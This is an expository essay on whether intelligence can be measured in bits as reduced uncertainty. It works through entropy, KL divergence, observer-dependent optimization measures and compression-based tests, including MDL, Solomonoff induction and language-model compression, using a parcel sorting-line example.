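# Measuring Intelligence as the Reduction of Uncertainty About the Future

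## Background: entropy and the claim that intelligence reduces uncertainty

In information theory, entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, given the probability of each possible outcome. Claude Shannon introduced the measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Its usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Several later theories use entropy to define intelligence. In the simplest version, an intelligent system reduces uncertainty about the future, and the more bits it removes, the more intelligent it is.

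Researchers now build measurements on this idea. Lawrence (2025), in *Jaynes’ World*, describes intelligence as "optimal uncertainty reduction" and uses the game of Twenty Questions as his example. Other work uses compression, because a system that predicts data well can also store the data in fewer bits. The Hutter Prize pays whoever compresses a file of Wikipedia text the most, and *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) traces the prize to the idea that the ability to compress is equivalent to intelligence. *Information Capacity* (2025) rates language models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measure a language model together with its tools, document search and environment. They also measure each component's contribution in bits, as the average code length without the component minus the average code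 length with it.

People who act on measurements of intelligence in bits need to test the claim that intelligence reduces uncertainty, and to know what that uncertainty is about. A developer who removes a retrieval tool because it reduces uncertainty by few bits is relying on this claim. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) uses an information-theoretic framework to conclude that current AI systems have agency but lack intelligence, and a reader who accepts that conclusion because of the framework is relying on the claim too.

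### The basic quantities on eight bins

Suppose a parcel travels down a sorting line and lands in one of eight bins. Unless someone intervenes, each bin has probability 1/8. Bin 8 is the best destination, and bin 1 is a shredder.

Write X for the bin and p(x) for the probability of bin x. The entropy of X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the parcel, this gives eight terms of 1/8 × 3, or 3 bits. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, starting with whether it is in the upper four bins and halving the remaining bins each time. Shannon proved that, up to the choice of unit, only this formula meets three requirements. Uncertainty should vary smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and be the same whether a choice is made all at once or in stages (here, 1 bit for the half and 2 bits for the bin within it). He put little weight on the theorem,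 though, and wrote that the real justification of his definitions would lie in their implications. He also showed that entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely, so no system can remove more than 3 bits of uncertainty about this parcel.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that remains on average once Y is known. If a sensor reports which half of the row the parcel is heading for, four equally likely bins remain, and H(X|Y) is 2 bits. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

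I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit

Lawrence measures how good a question is by this difference, entropy before the answer minus entropy after it. Shannon proved that, on average, knowing Y never raises the uncertainty about X, though a particular value of Y can raise it. Suppose a chute sends 90% of parcels to bin 8 and jams on the other 10%, which fall into any of the eight bins at random. A warning light comes on when the chute jams. Before looking at the light, an observer has about 0.67 bits of uncertainty. This drops to zero if the light is off and rises to 3 bits if it is on, so the average afterwards is 0.3 bits. The light is informative, but one time in ten it leaves the observer less certain than before, and a score computed from that episode alone would record a failure.

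Log loss is a forecast's penalty, equal to minus the log of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose a forecaster for the original line, without the chute, gives bin 8 a probability of 1/2 and each of the other seven bins 1/14. The penalty is 1 bit if the parcel lands in bin 8 and about 3.81 bits otherwise. Since parcels land evenly across the bins, the average penalty is about 3.46 bits. Log loss is also the ideal code length, the number of bits that a code built on the forecast would need to record the outcome. Qin and Zhang note that arithmetic coding, a standard way of turning predictions into a code, comes within 2 bits of this ideal for a whole message.

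An honest forecast of 1/8 for every bin would have cost 3 bits. The extra 0.46 bits is the KL divergence between the true distribution p and the forecast q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)] ≈ 0.46 bits

The average log loss always equals the entropy plus the KL divergence. (Textbooks often call KL divergence "relative entropy", the term in the title of Weissman's Stanford lecture notes, *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2024). Shannon used that phrase for something else, the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest entropy it could have with the same symbols.)

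The lopsided forecast has an entropy of about 2.40 bits, compared with 3 bits for a forecast that assigns 1/8 to every bin. It is more confident than the uniform forecast but does worse. A forecaster can become more confident by learning something or by overestimating how much he knows, and we can tell which only by comparing his forecasts with what happened.

### Two meanings of "reducing uncertainty about the future"

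So far, "uncertainty" has meant forecast uncertainty, the uncertainty of someone predicting where the parcel will land. But "reducing uncertainty about the future" can also mean reducing outcome entropy, which is how spread out the landing places are. Parcels may land all over the row or always in the same place. Either quantity can change without the other, and much of the claim's appeal comes from switching between the two meanings.

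Suppose a forecaster reads the sorting machine's settings and names the correct bin before every drop, but changes nothing. Forecast uncertainty is zero, but outcome entropy is still 3 bits, and about 125 of every thousand parcels still go into the shredder even though the forecaster correctly predicts each one.

If a metal chute welded above bin 8 replaces the forecaster, every parcel lands in that bin, so the outcome entropy is zero. The chute has no model of the line and makes no forecast. The outcome entropy would also be zero if the chute were welded above bin 1, although it would then destroy every parcel.

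| Arrangement | Forecast uncertainty | Outcome entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody predicts or intervenes (an onlooker's best guess is 1/8 per bin) | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Perfect forecaster who touches nothing | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Fixed chute above any one bin | no forecast exists | 0 bits |
| The same chute, and an onlooker who has not heard of it | 3 bits | 0 bits |

Hafez and colleagues use H(S′|S,A), the uncertainty that remains about the next state S′ given the agent's internal state S and its action A. This equals the agent's forecast uncertainty if the agent has learned the right probabilities, but the person running the measurement computes it from the statistics of the whole line, so the formula can hide the difference between forecast uncertainty and outcome entropy. For the fixed chute, H(S′|S,A) is zero because the outcome never varies, even though the chute makes no forecasts. In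 general, conditional entropy can never exceed entropy, so anything that reduces the outcome entropy to zero also reduces H(S′|S,A) to zero. The reverse does not hold, because with a perfect forecaster H(S′|S,A) is zero even when the outcomes vary.

A measure's ranking of agents can change completely depending on which reading it follows. Hafez and colleagues' main quantity, bi-predictability, is the mutual information between (S,A) and S′ divided by the sum of the entropies H(S), H(A) and H(S′). If S is what the agent reads off the machine and S′ is the final bin, the perfect forecaster has 3 bits in S, none in A and 3 bits in S′. S and S′ share all 3 bits, so bi-predictability is 3/6 = 0.5, the highest value the theory allows outside quantum systems. An agent that reads the same settings and redirects every parcel to bin 8 leaves no variation in S′, so the mutual information is zero and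 so is bi-predictability.

This is a one-step toy case, and Hafez and colleagues designed the quantity to track how tightly a running system is coupled to its surroundings. They have some evidence that it does. Their trained agents controlling a simulated running robot settled at a bi-predictability of about 0.33. When they disturbed the robot or its surroundings in 168 trials, an alarm based on bi-predictability and related quantities caught about 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for an alarm based on the reward. Their verdict on current AI depends on their definition of intelligence, not on these measurements. The definition requires a system to monitor its own bi-predictability and reorganize what it can observe and do, which current systems do not explicitly do.

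### Shannon's measure and his warning

Shannon developed his theory for engineers who had to send messages over telegraph and telephone lines. He described their problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Messages usually have meaning, but Shannon wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." His reason was that the designer does not know which message the sender will choose, so the equipment has to work for all of them. Its design therefore depends on how many messages are possible and how probable each one is.

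The same exclusion applies to every measure built on entropy. If the labels on bin 8 and the shredder were swapped, every number computed above for the undisturbed line would stay the same. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares two messages, one that resolves ten bits of uncertainty about tomorrow's weather and another that resolves ten bits about which treatment will prolong a patient's life. Both reduce entropy by the same amount, but they differ in their bearing on action. On this view, an agent needs less uncertainty about what would change if it acted differently.

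By the mid-1950s, researchers were applying information theory to biology, psychology, linguistics and economics. In *The Bandwagon*, a short editorial for other information theorists, Shannon (1956) asked for restraint. He thought the subject had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He described its core as a branch of mathematics, with basic results aimed in a specific direction that is not necessarily relevant to psychology or economics. He expected many of the concepts to prove useful in these other fields and found some early results promising, but he said that establishing an application takes slow work with hypotheses and experiments. For example, he wrote that the claim that a human being behaves like an ideal decoder in some situations must be tested experimentally under many conditions.

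This warning applies to the claim that intelligence reduces uncertainty. Shannon's theorems do not imply that intelligent systems reduce entropy, so the claim must be either a definition, which people may accept or reject, or a hypothesis that some observation could refute. *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (Greer, 2026) quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who doubted that the theory applied even to ordinary common sense. Greer also objects that Shannon's formula assumes a closed set of events with fixed probabilities, and that real intelligence does not work under those conditions.

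### Kovach's theory

Kovach (2014) states the claim directly in *The Computational Theory of Intelligence*, writing that the goal of any intelligent agent is to "reduce the randomness in its environment ...". This sounds like the second reading, in which the parcels stop scattering.

His mathematics, however, is about the randomness of the learner's own outputs. He describes intelligence as a mapping from inputs to outputs that adjusts itself step by step to reduce an error. At each step, a given input can lead to several outputs, each with some probability. Kovach takes the entropy of those probabilities, averages it over all inputs, and shows that it falls to zero as learning goes on. On the sorting line, suppose that each parcel carries one of eight labels and a learner has to guess from the label which of eight bins the parcel will land in. At first the learner guesses at random, and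 the entropy is 3 bits for every label. After training it gives one fixed answer per label, and the entropy is zero. Training has made the learner's guesses less random without changing where the parcels land.

The claim that intelligence reduces uncertainty follows mostly from Kovach's definition. He counts a process as intelligent only if its outputs converge on the intended ones, and any process that always gives the same output for the same input has zero entropy. A learner that settled on the wrong bin for every label would also have zero entropy. Kovach concedes something close to this when he notes that an arbitrary but consistent mapping would satisfy his definitions while amounting to "complete memorization". The words "in some meaningful way" are meant to rule out such cases, but the entropy formula has no term for whether a mapping is meaningful.

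Kovach ends the theoretical part with a postulate that computational intelligence locally minimizes and globally maximizes Rényi entropy, a family of measures that includes Shannon's as a limiting case. The global part comes from thermodynamics, where lowering the entropy of one part of a system raises that of the rest by at least as much. Kovach rightly calls the condition necessary but not sufficient, since a refrigerator would seem to meet it. In one of his two demonstrations, a simulated agent wanders over a hilly surface and adjusts its steps so that the heights it visits are spread as evenly as possible. This raises outcome entropy, contrary to the opening claim that intelligence reduces uncertainty.

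### Two rival accounts

The main alternative defines intelligence by the achievement of goals, a view associated above all with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Some authors join the two ideas, as Hochberg (2023), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, does when he defines intelligence as "the resolution of uncertainty producing a result or goal". Decision theory supplies the other rival, an account of rational choice. It assigns each outcome x a utility u(x), a number for how good the outcome is for the agent, and tells the agent to choose the action a with the highest expected utility:

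EU(a) = Σ p(x|a) u(x)

Suppose the shredder has utility 0 and each bin after it is worth one more, up to 7 for bin 8. If the parcels scatter, the expected utility is 3.5, even if an agent predicts perfectly where they will land but doesn't touch them. A chute above bin 8 raises the expected utility to 7 and a chute above the shredder lowers it to 0, though both reduce the outcome entropy to zero. If an agent found a chute above the shredder and could only remove it, it would do so, raising the outcome entropy from 0 to 3 bits and the expected utility from 0 to 3.5. If intelligence is equated with lower outcome entropy, removing the chute has to count as a step backwards.

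Defenders of entropy can reply that expected utility needs someone to supply the utilities, which may be unknown for an animal or a trained network, whereas entropy needs only probabilities and has the same unit for every task. The two approaches also coincide in one case. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) treats choosing a probability distribution as an action scored by log loss, and the smallest achievable expected losses are then entropies. If someone only has to state probabilities for the parcel and is scored by log loss, the best action is to assign 1/8 to every bin, which gives an expected loss of 3 bits. Someone who has to get the parcel into bin 8 faces a different loss, and the entropy alone no longer gives the expected loss of the best action.

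## Choosing the states, the time span and the baseline

The figures for the sorting line so far assume, without justification, eight bins, an outcome measured at the moment of landing, and an undisturbed line on which each bin has probability 1/8. Anyone measuring a real system has to choose the states, the time span and the baseline, and these choices can change the number of bits or even turn a reduction in entropy into an increase.

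### The states

Suppose the warehouse starts recording where in bin 8 a parcel lies, using 100 equally likely slots. The entropy of the undisturbed line becomes

H = 3 + (1/8) log₂ 100 ≈ 3.83 bits

because one parcel in eight now leaves a further choice among 100 slots. Nothing has happened to the parcels. With a chute above bin 8, the outcome entropy used to be zero, but it is now log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. On this count the chute raises entropy by 2.81 bits, while a chute above the shredder still lowers it to zero.

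Samid (2010), in *Shannon Revisited*, imagines a search for a missing person who could be anywhere on Earth. If the searchers ask only whether the person is in America or elsewhere, and give each answer a probability of 1/2, the entropy is 1 bit. If they list five regions, counting North and South America separately, and give each a probability of 1/5, the entropy is 2.32 bits, although their knowledge hasn't changed. Samid blames the arbitrary list of outcomes, but America's total probability also changes from 1/2 to 2/5. Using 2/5 in both cases gives 0.97 bits for the coarse question and 2.32 for the fine one, so the grouping affects the entropy even when the probabilities are consistent.

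His remedy is to specify the problem that the knowledge is meant to solve. He defines an interval of indifference, a range so narrow that nobody cares where in it the true value lies, and an interval of futility, a range so wide that knowing the value lies within it is useless. Only changes between these two scales count. If nobody cares where in bin 8 a parcel lies, the slots no longer count and the entropy is 3 bits again. This is sensible, but it makes the number of bits depend on what somebody wants, and entropy was attractive because it needed only probabilities.

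Measures that compare two distributions depend less on how finely the states are divided. If parcels spread evenly over a bin's 100 slots with or without the chute, the KL divergence of the chute's results from the undisturbed line is log₂[(1/100)/(1/800)] = 3 bits, the same as with eight undivided bins. The sensor that reports which half of the row a parcel is heading for still supplies 1 bit of mutual information. Splitting a state raises the divergence only if the two distributions differ in the added detail, and raises the mutual information only if the sensor carries information about that detail.

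Continuous measurements have no natural smallest slot. Samid notes that the entropy of a histogram grows without limit as its columns get narrower. If parcels land evenly along an eight-meter row, columns one meter wide give 3 bits and columns one millimeter wide give about 12.97. The usual substitute is differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral over the probability density:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx

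The differential entropy of the row is 3 bits with position in meters and about −6.97 bits with position in kilometers. Changing units shifts the entropy before and after an intervention equally, so the difference stays the same. Other changes of coordinates can alter the difference. Suppose parcels arrive at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 8 meters per second, and a governor narrows this to an even spread between 7 and 8. Differential entropy falls by 3 bits if we record speed, but by only about 1.65 bits if we record kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. The KL divergence of the governed distribution from the ungoverned one is 3 bits either way. Mutual information is also the same in both coordinates.

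KL divergence still requires someone to choose a second distribution. A reader of *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, a research post by Ramana, Abram, Josiah and Daniel, proposed entropy as the natural way to measure an optimizer. The reply was that differential entropy depends on the coordinate system, while relative entropy depends on a chosen underlying measure.

### One moment or the whole path

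*Meaning and Agency* (Demski, 2023) discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot predict the turns, so he is very unsure of the trajectory, but he is almost certain of the end state, which is arriving at the airport on time.

The sorting line can show the same thing in two steps. Without an agent, every parcel passes the same scanner and then lands in one of the eight bins. The middle state never varies, so the end state and the trajectory both have 3 bits of entropy. An agent then takes over, parks each parcel on one of 16 holding racks at random, and delivers it to bin 8. If M is the rack and X is the final bin,

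H(M,X) = H(M) + H(X|M) = 4 + 0 = 4 bits

The agent has lowered the end-state entropy from 3 bits to 0 and raised the trajectory entropy from 3 bits to 4. End-state entropy is the right measure if only delivery matters, but the route also matters if some racks damage parcels.

*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* argues for starting with trajectories. The question "how likely is this state?" is incomplete until someone names a time, and the answer is then the total probability of every trajectory that passes through the state at that time:

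P(state c at time t) = Σ P(ω), over all trajectories ω with ω(t) = c

Trajectory probabilities determine the end-state probabilities, but not the reverse. Logging whole trajectories is safer, because a log of final bins doesn't record what happened on the way.

The stopping time also matters. Suppose parcels in bin 8 leave by van for 32 equally likely addresses, while parcels in the other bins stay put. When a parcel lands, a chute above bin 8 has cut the outcome entropy from 3 bits to 0. By evening, the entropy is 5 bits with the chute and about 3.63 without it. The chute helps the customers, but it counts as reducing entropy only if the measurement stops when the parcel lands in the bin.

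### Whose probabilities

A visitor who doesn't know that the router sends every parcel to bin 8 gives each of the eight bins a probability of 1/8. When a parcel lands in bin 8, the visitor's log loss is 3 bits. The engineer who programmed the router gives bin 8 a probability of 1, so her log loss is zero. If we measure the router's achievement by the surprise it causes or the uncertainty it removes, she has to conclude that it achieves nothing.

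Garrett Baker made this objection in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 forum post by mattmacdermott that reviews ways to measure in bits how strongly something steers the world toward a goal. Baker found it strange that knowing more about an agent's inner workings should make its results less optimized, or that writing an optimization algorithm yourself should stop it from being one. Another participant replied that the measure is meant to be relative to a prior, here the probabilities of someone who believes no optimizer is at work. It measures how surprising the result would be to that person, which the engineer can calculate as well as the visitor can, without sharing the belief.

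Baker answered that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. He compared the proposal to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. The other participant said that surprise measures the amount of optimization without defining optimization, just as length measures an object without defining "object". But a third participant pointed out that an object's length does not seem to depend on what anyone believes.

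One commenter's example of a tidying robot makes the reply more precise. The robot's builder is sure that it will tidy the room, and thinks that without it the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048. If the room ends up tidy, the robot scores −log₂(1/2048) = 11 bits. None of these bits come from doubt about the robot, and the score rises if the builder becomes more confident that the room would stay messy without it. The commenter concluded that the bits measure a difference between the world and a counterfactual, not a resolution of uncertainty. This answers Baker's objection about knowing the program, but it also means that the robot can score 11 bits without anyone becoming less uncertain.

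The same commenter suggested a controlled experiment for anyone who distrusts counterfactuals. The builder sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot, then sets it up again and records what happens without it. This gives frequencies that people with different beliefs can check, but confirming a large number of bits takes many trials. If a tidy room has a probability of 1/2048 (11 bits) without the robot, it appears on average once in 2,048 trials. If the builder runs 300 trials without the robot and never sees a tidy room, the usual 95% upper bound on the probability is about 1%, which supports a claim of at least 6.6 bits but not 11.

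The frequencies also depend on what the experimenter allows to vary. Suppose the settings of an undisturbed sorting machine determine which bin a parcel lands in. If the experimenter resets the machine to exactly the same settings before each drop, every parcel lands in the same bin and the 3 bits of scatter disappear.

In *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, two of the collaborators, Josiah and Daniel, accept the dependence on an observer. They hold that probability and possibility are always relative to what some agent knows, since only one trajectory happens. The post treats this as harmless because it aims to find out when thinking of something as a maximizer helps people predict it. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* accepts a similar dependence by defining optimization as reducing the bits needed to describe a system's state under a particular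 encoding. The dependence is more of a problem for ranking machines, because two testers with different priors can watch the same machine and report different numbers of bits.

### What would have happened otherwise

The reply to Baker relies on a baseline distribution. In mattmacdermott's setup, this can represent what happens if the agent does nothing or if it takes some default action. These two baselines can differ greatly. For example, the router might work a lever with 16 positions, half of which send the parcel to bin 8, and it might have replaced an older router that got 90% of parcels there.

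| Baseline | Probability of bin 8 | Bits credited to the new router |
|---|---|---|
| No router, parcels scatter | 1/8 | 3 |
| Lever set at random | 1/2 | 1 |
| Old router | 0.9 | 0.15 |

The table gives the KL divergence, in bits, of the new router's results from each baseline. The first row measures everything that installing the router changed, including the lever. The second measures only how well the router chooses among the lever's positions, and the third measures its improvement on the old router. A supplier would prefer to quote the first figure, but a customer deciding whether to upgrade needs the third. A baseline that gives bin 8 a probability of zero, such as a chute fixed above the shredder, would make the divergence infinite.

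Counting every conceivable outcome equally does not give a neutral baseline. One commenter on the same post imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. Anything credited with keeping those laws intact would then look like a very powerful optimizer, even though the laws would have held without it.

Demski objects that the baseline without an agent is harder to construct than it looks. In the airport example, Yudkowsky's measure compares the friend with a driver who turns at random at each intersection, and the visitor would not expect such a driver to get him anywhere. But if we sampled from the visitor's actual beliefs, the turns would look random and the car would still reach the airport promptly, because he trusts his friend. To get the baseline, he has to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping the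 rest of his beliefs fixed. Demski suspects that an algorithm for doing this would need an "agency detector" to pick out what to forget. The measure could then be used to check agents that someone had already located, but not to locate them.

What to remove is obvious when the router is bolted onto the line, but not when the same software runs the belt and steers the parcels. Deleting all of the software stops the belt, so no parcel reaches any bin. Deleting only the steering code restores the 1/8 probability for each bin, but someone first has to work out which code does the steering.

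One reader defended the measure by saying that people do this kind of deletion all the time, as when they judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation. Demski agreed that the results can be meaningful, but doubted that a satisfying mathematical version exists without some other way of detecting agents. His objection matters little for a test in which the examiner swaps one known policy for another, but it matters a great deal if someone claims to have discovered an agent inside an unfamiliar trained network by counting bits.

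Demski's alternative uses the observer's actual beliefs as the baseline. Alice sees Bob as an agent pursuing a goal if, after learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice to pursue that goal herself. An onlooker who doesn't know which lever positions lead to bin 8 would copy the router, so she sees it as an agent.

This gives a yes or no instead of a number of bits. Demski hoped to recover a partial ranking by asking whose choice Alice would still follow after learning someone else's, but a reader found a case in which these comparisons don't form a ranking. Three advisers give Alice signals about a hidden coin. She follows the second over the first and the third over the second, but she doesn't always follow the third over the first, because she can tell from the first adviser's signal when the third has failed.

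Another difficulty is that an expert who knows the levers better than the router does has no reason to copy it. One reader made a similar point about children, who are clearly agents even to adults who do everything more competently. Demski replied that children often surprise him in pursuit of their goals. Where they don't, he suggested judging them from the viewpoint of an observer with less information or computing power, but somebody then has to choose that observer.

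### How narrow is a target that the agent will hit?

*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* points out a puzzle in the common description of an optimizer as something that has a high probability of hitting a narrow target. "Narrow" needs some measure of size, and the most natural one is probability. But anyone who expects the optimizer to succeed must think the target is likely, so by that measure it isn't narrow. For example, bin 8 has a probability of 1/8 when the router is off and 1 when it is on.

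Alex Flint's account of optimization looks at how the whole system develops and does not compare it with a world without the agent, but it still needs a way to measure the size of a set of states. For Flint, a system optimizes if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. The post notes that an arbitrary system has no standard measure of size. Some systems have a natural distance between states, but for others the obvious choice is a probability distribution, which raises the original problem again.

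A reader suggested measuring the target by its probability in the absence of any agent. The reply accepted that this might work, but said that a principled way to define that probability can be hard to find. It is easier when the observer is unsure whether an agent is present. If an onlooker thinks there is an even chance that the router is on, he gives bin 8 a probability of

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16

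He still assigns bin 8 a probability of 1/8 given that the router is off, and that figure is already part of his beliefs. He can therefore call the target narrow by this figure and likely by the first without contradicting himself. The reply expressed sympathy for this solution but did not accept it as a definition of an optimizing system, because the system would stop counting as one once the onlooker was certain it was there.

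How much this matters depends on the kind of process. *Selection vs Control* points out that a controller gets only one path through the world, so its target is small only in comparison with possibilities that never happened. It describes selection processes as much easier to evaluate objectively. For example, if a program tests 1,000 routing plans and keeps the best, its log also contains the scores of the other 999. If no other plan did as well, the chosen one is in the top 1/1,000 of the plans tested, which corresponds to about 10 bits. Calculating this figure doesn't require imagining outcomes that never happened, but the figure does depend on how the program generated the plans.

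### What a claim in bits must declare

A reader can check a claim that an agent removes or adds some number of bits only if it states:

- the outcomes that count as different and, for continuous quantities, the coordinates and the resolution
- when the measurement stops, and whether it covers the end state or the whole trajectory
- where the probabilities come from: an observer with stated knowledge, or a set of trials with a stated number of runs and stated conditions that varied between them
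- what took the agent's place in the baseline, and what stayed the same
- which quantity the bits refer to (a fall in entropy, mutual information, KL divergence or the log loss on one outcome), and whether the figure is an average

For the router, "it removes 3 bits" might become: "We fed in 10,000 parcels with the router disconnected and 10,000 with it running, while the machine's settings varied as they ordinarily do. We recorded which of the eight bins each parcel was in at the moment it landed. The estimated entropy of the landing bin was 3 bits with the router disconnected and 0 bits with it running."

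## Scoring forecasts by how well they compress data

A forecaster can prove they know something about where parcels land by recording the landings in fewer bits than someone who knows nothing would need. Anyone can check this by comparing the file lengths and confirming that the shorter file unpacks to the original record. The test concerns only forecast uncertainty.

### From a forecast to a code and back

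Suppose the forecaster who gave one bin a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/14 has learned to read the machine a little. He now names his favored bin before each drop, and he is right half the time. His average log loss is

1/2 × log₂ 2 + 1/2 × log₂ 14 ≈ 0.5 + 1.90 = 2.40 bits

compared with 3 bits for someone who always gives every bin 1/8. Over 1,000 parcels he should need about 2,404 bits instead of 3,000.

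Arithmetic coding turns this saving into a shorter file. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the bins in proportion to their forecast probabilities. It keeps the piece for the bin where the parcel landed, divides that piece according to the next forecast, and so on. Suppose the forecaster names bin 8 three times in a row and the parcels land in bins 8, 8 and 3. Bins 1 to 7 share the lower half of each interval, and bin 8 has the upper half.

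| Parcel lands in | Interval the coder keeps | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Bin 8 | 0.5 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Bin 8 | 0.75 to 1 | 1/4 |
| Bin 3 | 0.7857 to 0.8036 | 1/56 |

The coder then writes enough binary digits to pick out the last interval. Seven are enough, since every number that begins 0.1100101 in binary lies between 0.7891 and 0.7969. The forecaster's log loss on the three parcels is 1 + 1 + 3.81 = 5.81 bits, so the code is a little over 1 bit longer than the ideal. An excess of under 2 bits is negligible over 1,000 parcels.

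To decode the message, the receiver runs the same forecaster. The number lies in the upper half of the first interval, so the first parcel landed in bin 8. The receiver gives the forecaster that result, gets the second forecast, divides the interval again and reads the next bin.

A compressor can also be turned into a forecaster. If it needs ℓ bits for the record so far and ℓₓ bits for the same record with bin x added, we can treat it as giving bin x a probability proportional to 2^−(ℓₓ − ℓ). In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used this method to make gzip, a file-compression program, complete photographs from the left half of each row of pixels. Its completions were much noisier than those of Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They add that good compression doesn't guarantee good completions. Log loss scores each forecast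 given the data that really came before it, but a model writing a completion forecasts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

### Solomonoff induction

The forecaster needed to know something about the machine. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 a way to forecast without knowing in advance what kind of regularity to look for, which is to use every possible forecasting program at once. Fix a programming language, and give each program q a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The probability of a record x is then the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the programs give it:

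S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) q(x)

No term in the sum is negative, so S(x) is at least as large as any single term. Taking logs gives a bound on the total loss:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any program by at most the program's length in bits. Suppose the bins follow a complicated cycle, and a 200-bit program predicts every landing perfectly. The mixture then loses at most 200 bits in total, however many parcels arrive. A forecaster who gives every bin a probability of 1/8 has lost more than 200 bits after 67 parcels. After 10,000 parcels, the mixture's average loss is at most 0.02 bits per parcel.

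The bound holds for every record, wherever it came from, but it is weak if no short program predicts the record well. It also depends on the programming language. Translating programs from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the record grows. But for 1,000 parcels, only 3,000 bits are at stake, and somebody could design a language in which the 200-bit program takes 10,000 bits.

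Nobody can compute the mixture, for the same reason that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given record and then halts. To find the shortest program by search, we would have to run all the shorter ones. Some of these never halt, and no general method can tell them from programs that are merely slow. A working compressor sets an upper limit on a record's Kolmogorov complexity, and a better compressor may lower that limit, but neither proves that no shorter program exists. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that for any formal system of proof there is some length L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L, although nearly all long strings do. The paper puts L at no more than a few thousand bits for typical machines, and most files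 that people compress are much larger than that.

### Charging for the model

A receiver who doesn't have the forecaster can't decode his messages. Leaving his size out of the bill also invites cheating. A "forecaster" who has simply copied down the 1,000 landings has a log loss of zero on them, but the copy takes 3,000 bits. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, charges for the model H as well as for the data given the model:

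total length = L(H) − log₂ P(x|H)

The copy now takes 3,000 bits, the same as giving every bin a probability of 1/8. If the forecaster that needs 2.40 bits per parcel is a 700-bit program, its total for 1,000 parcels is about 3,104 bits, which is more than the copy takes. Its total becomes smaller than the copy's at about 1,174 parcels. A large model can therefore need a large body of data before its better predictions make up for its size.

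Delétang and colleagues show how much counting a language model's parameters affects its compression score. They compressed enwik9, the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia, and reported the compressed size as a share of the original, with and without the size of the model's parameters included.

| Compressor | Data only | Data and model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0% | 23.0% |
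| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on a tenth of the file | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

At 2 bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the file. If both models' compression rates stayed the same on more text, Chinchilla would overtake the small transformer only after about 1.6 terabytes.

Compression rates that leave out the model's own size still give some indication of how general its predictions are. Chinchilla, though trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 48.0% of their original size and speech recordings to 21.0%. (These figures come from the paper's table of results; its abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%.) At best, the image format PNG compressed the same patches to 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC compressed the recordings to 30.3%. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled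 the size of both the image and speech data.

Prequential coding avoids sending the parameters. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and train it on each item after encoding or decoding it, so besides the coded data, the message needs to include only the training program. For example, a learner who knows that one of the bins has a chute above it, but not which one, needs 3 bits for the first parcel and none for the rest. Naming the bin in advance would also have taken 3 bits. Delétang and colleagues note that this method penalizes very large networks less than counting every parameter does, but that the training would have required too much computation with their models.

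*Information Capacity* lowers a model's score for the computation it uses instead of for its size. Models of different sizes from the same series then get about the same score, because the larger ones save more bits but use more computation. A buyer who pays for computing time may want this comparison. Someone who wants to know whether a model has found a pattern or memorized the data should lower the score for size or test the model on text written after its training ended.

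### Compression as a test of intelligence

Matt Mahoney proposed compression as an alternative to the Turing test in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). In Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Mahoney's argument is that the judge relies on his own estimate J of how people answer. The machine wins if its answers surprise the judge less, on average, than the person's do:

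H_J(M) < H_J(L)

Here M and L are the probabilities of the machine's and the person's answers, and H_J is the average log loss of the judge's forecast. Suppose people answer a question "yes" 70% of the time, but the judge believes they do so 90% of the time. The judge's average log loss is 0.15 bits for a machine that always says "yes" and 1.10 bits for real people, so the machine seems more human than they do. Yet the machine would be useless for compressing human answers, because it gives "no" a probability of zero. A machine can fool a judge just by understanding the judge's mistakes, but to compress text to its limit it must assign the right probability to everything people write. Mahoney concluded that optimal compression is harder than passing the test.

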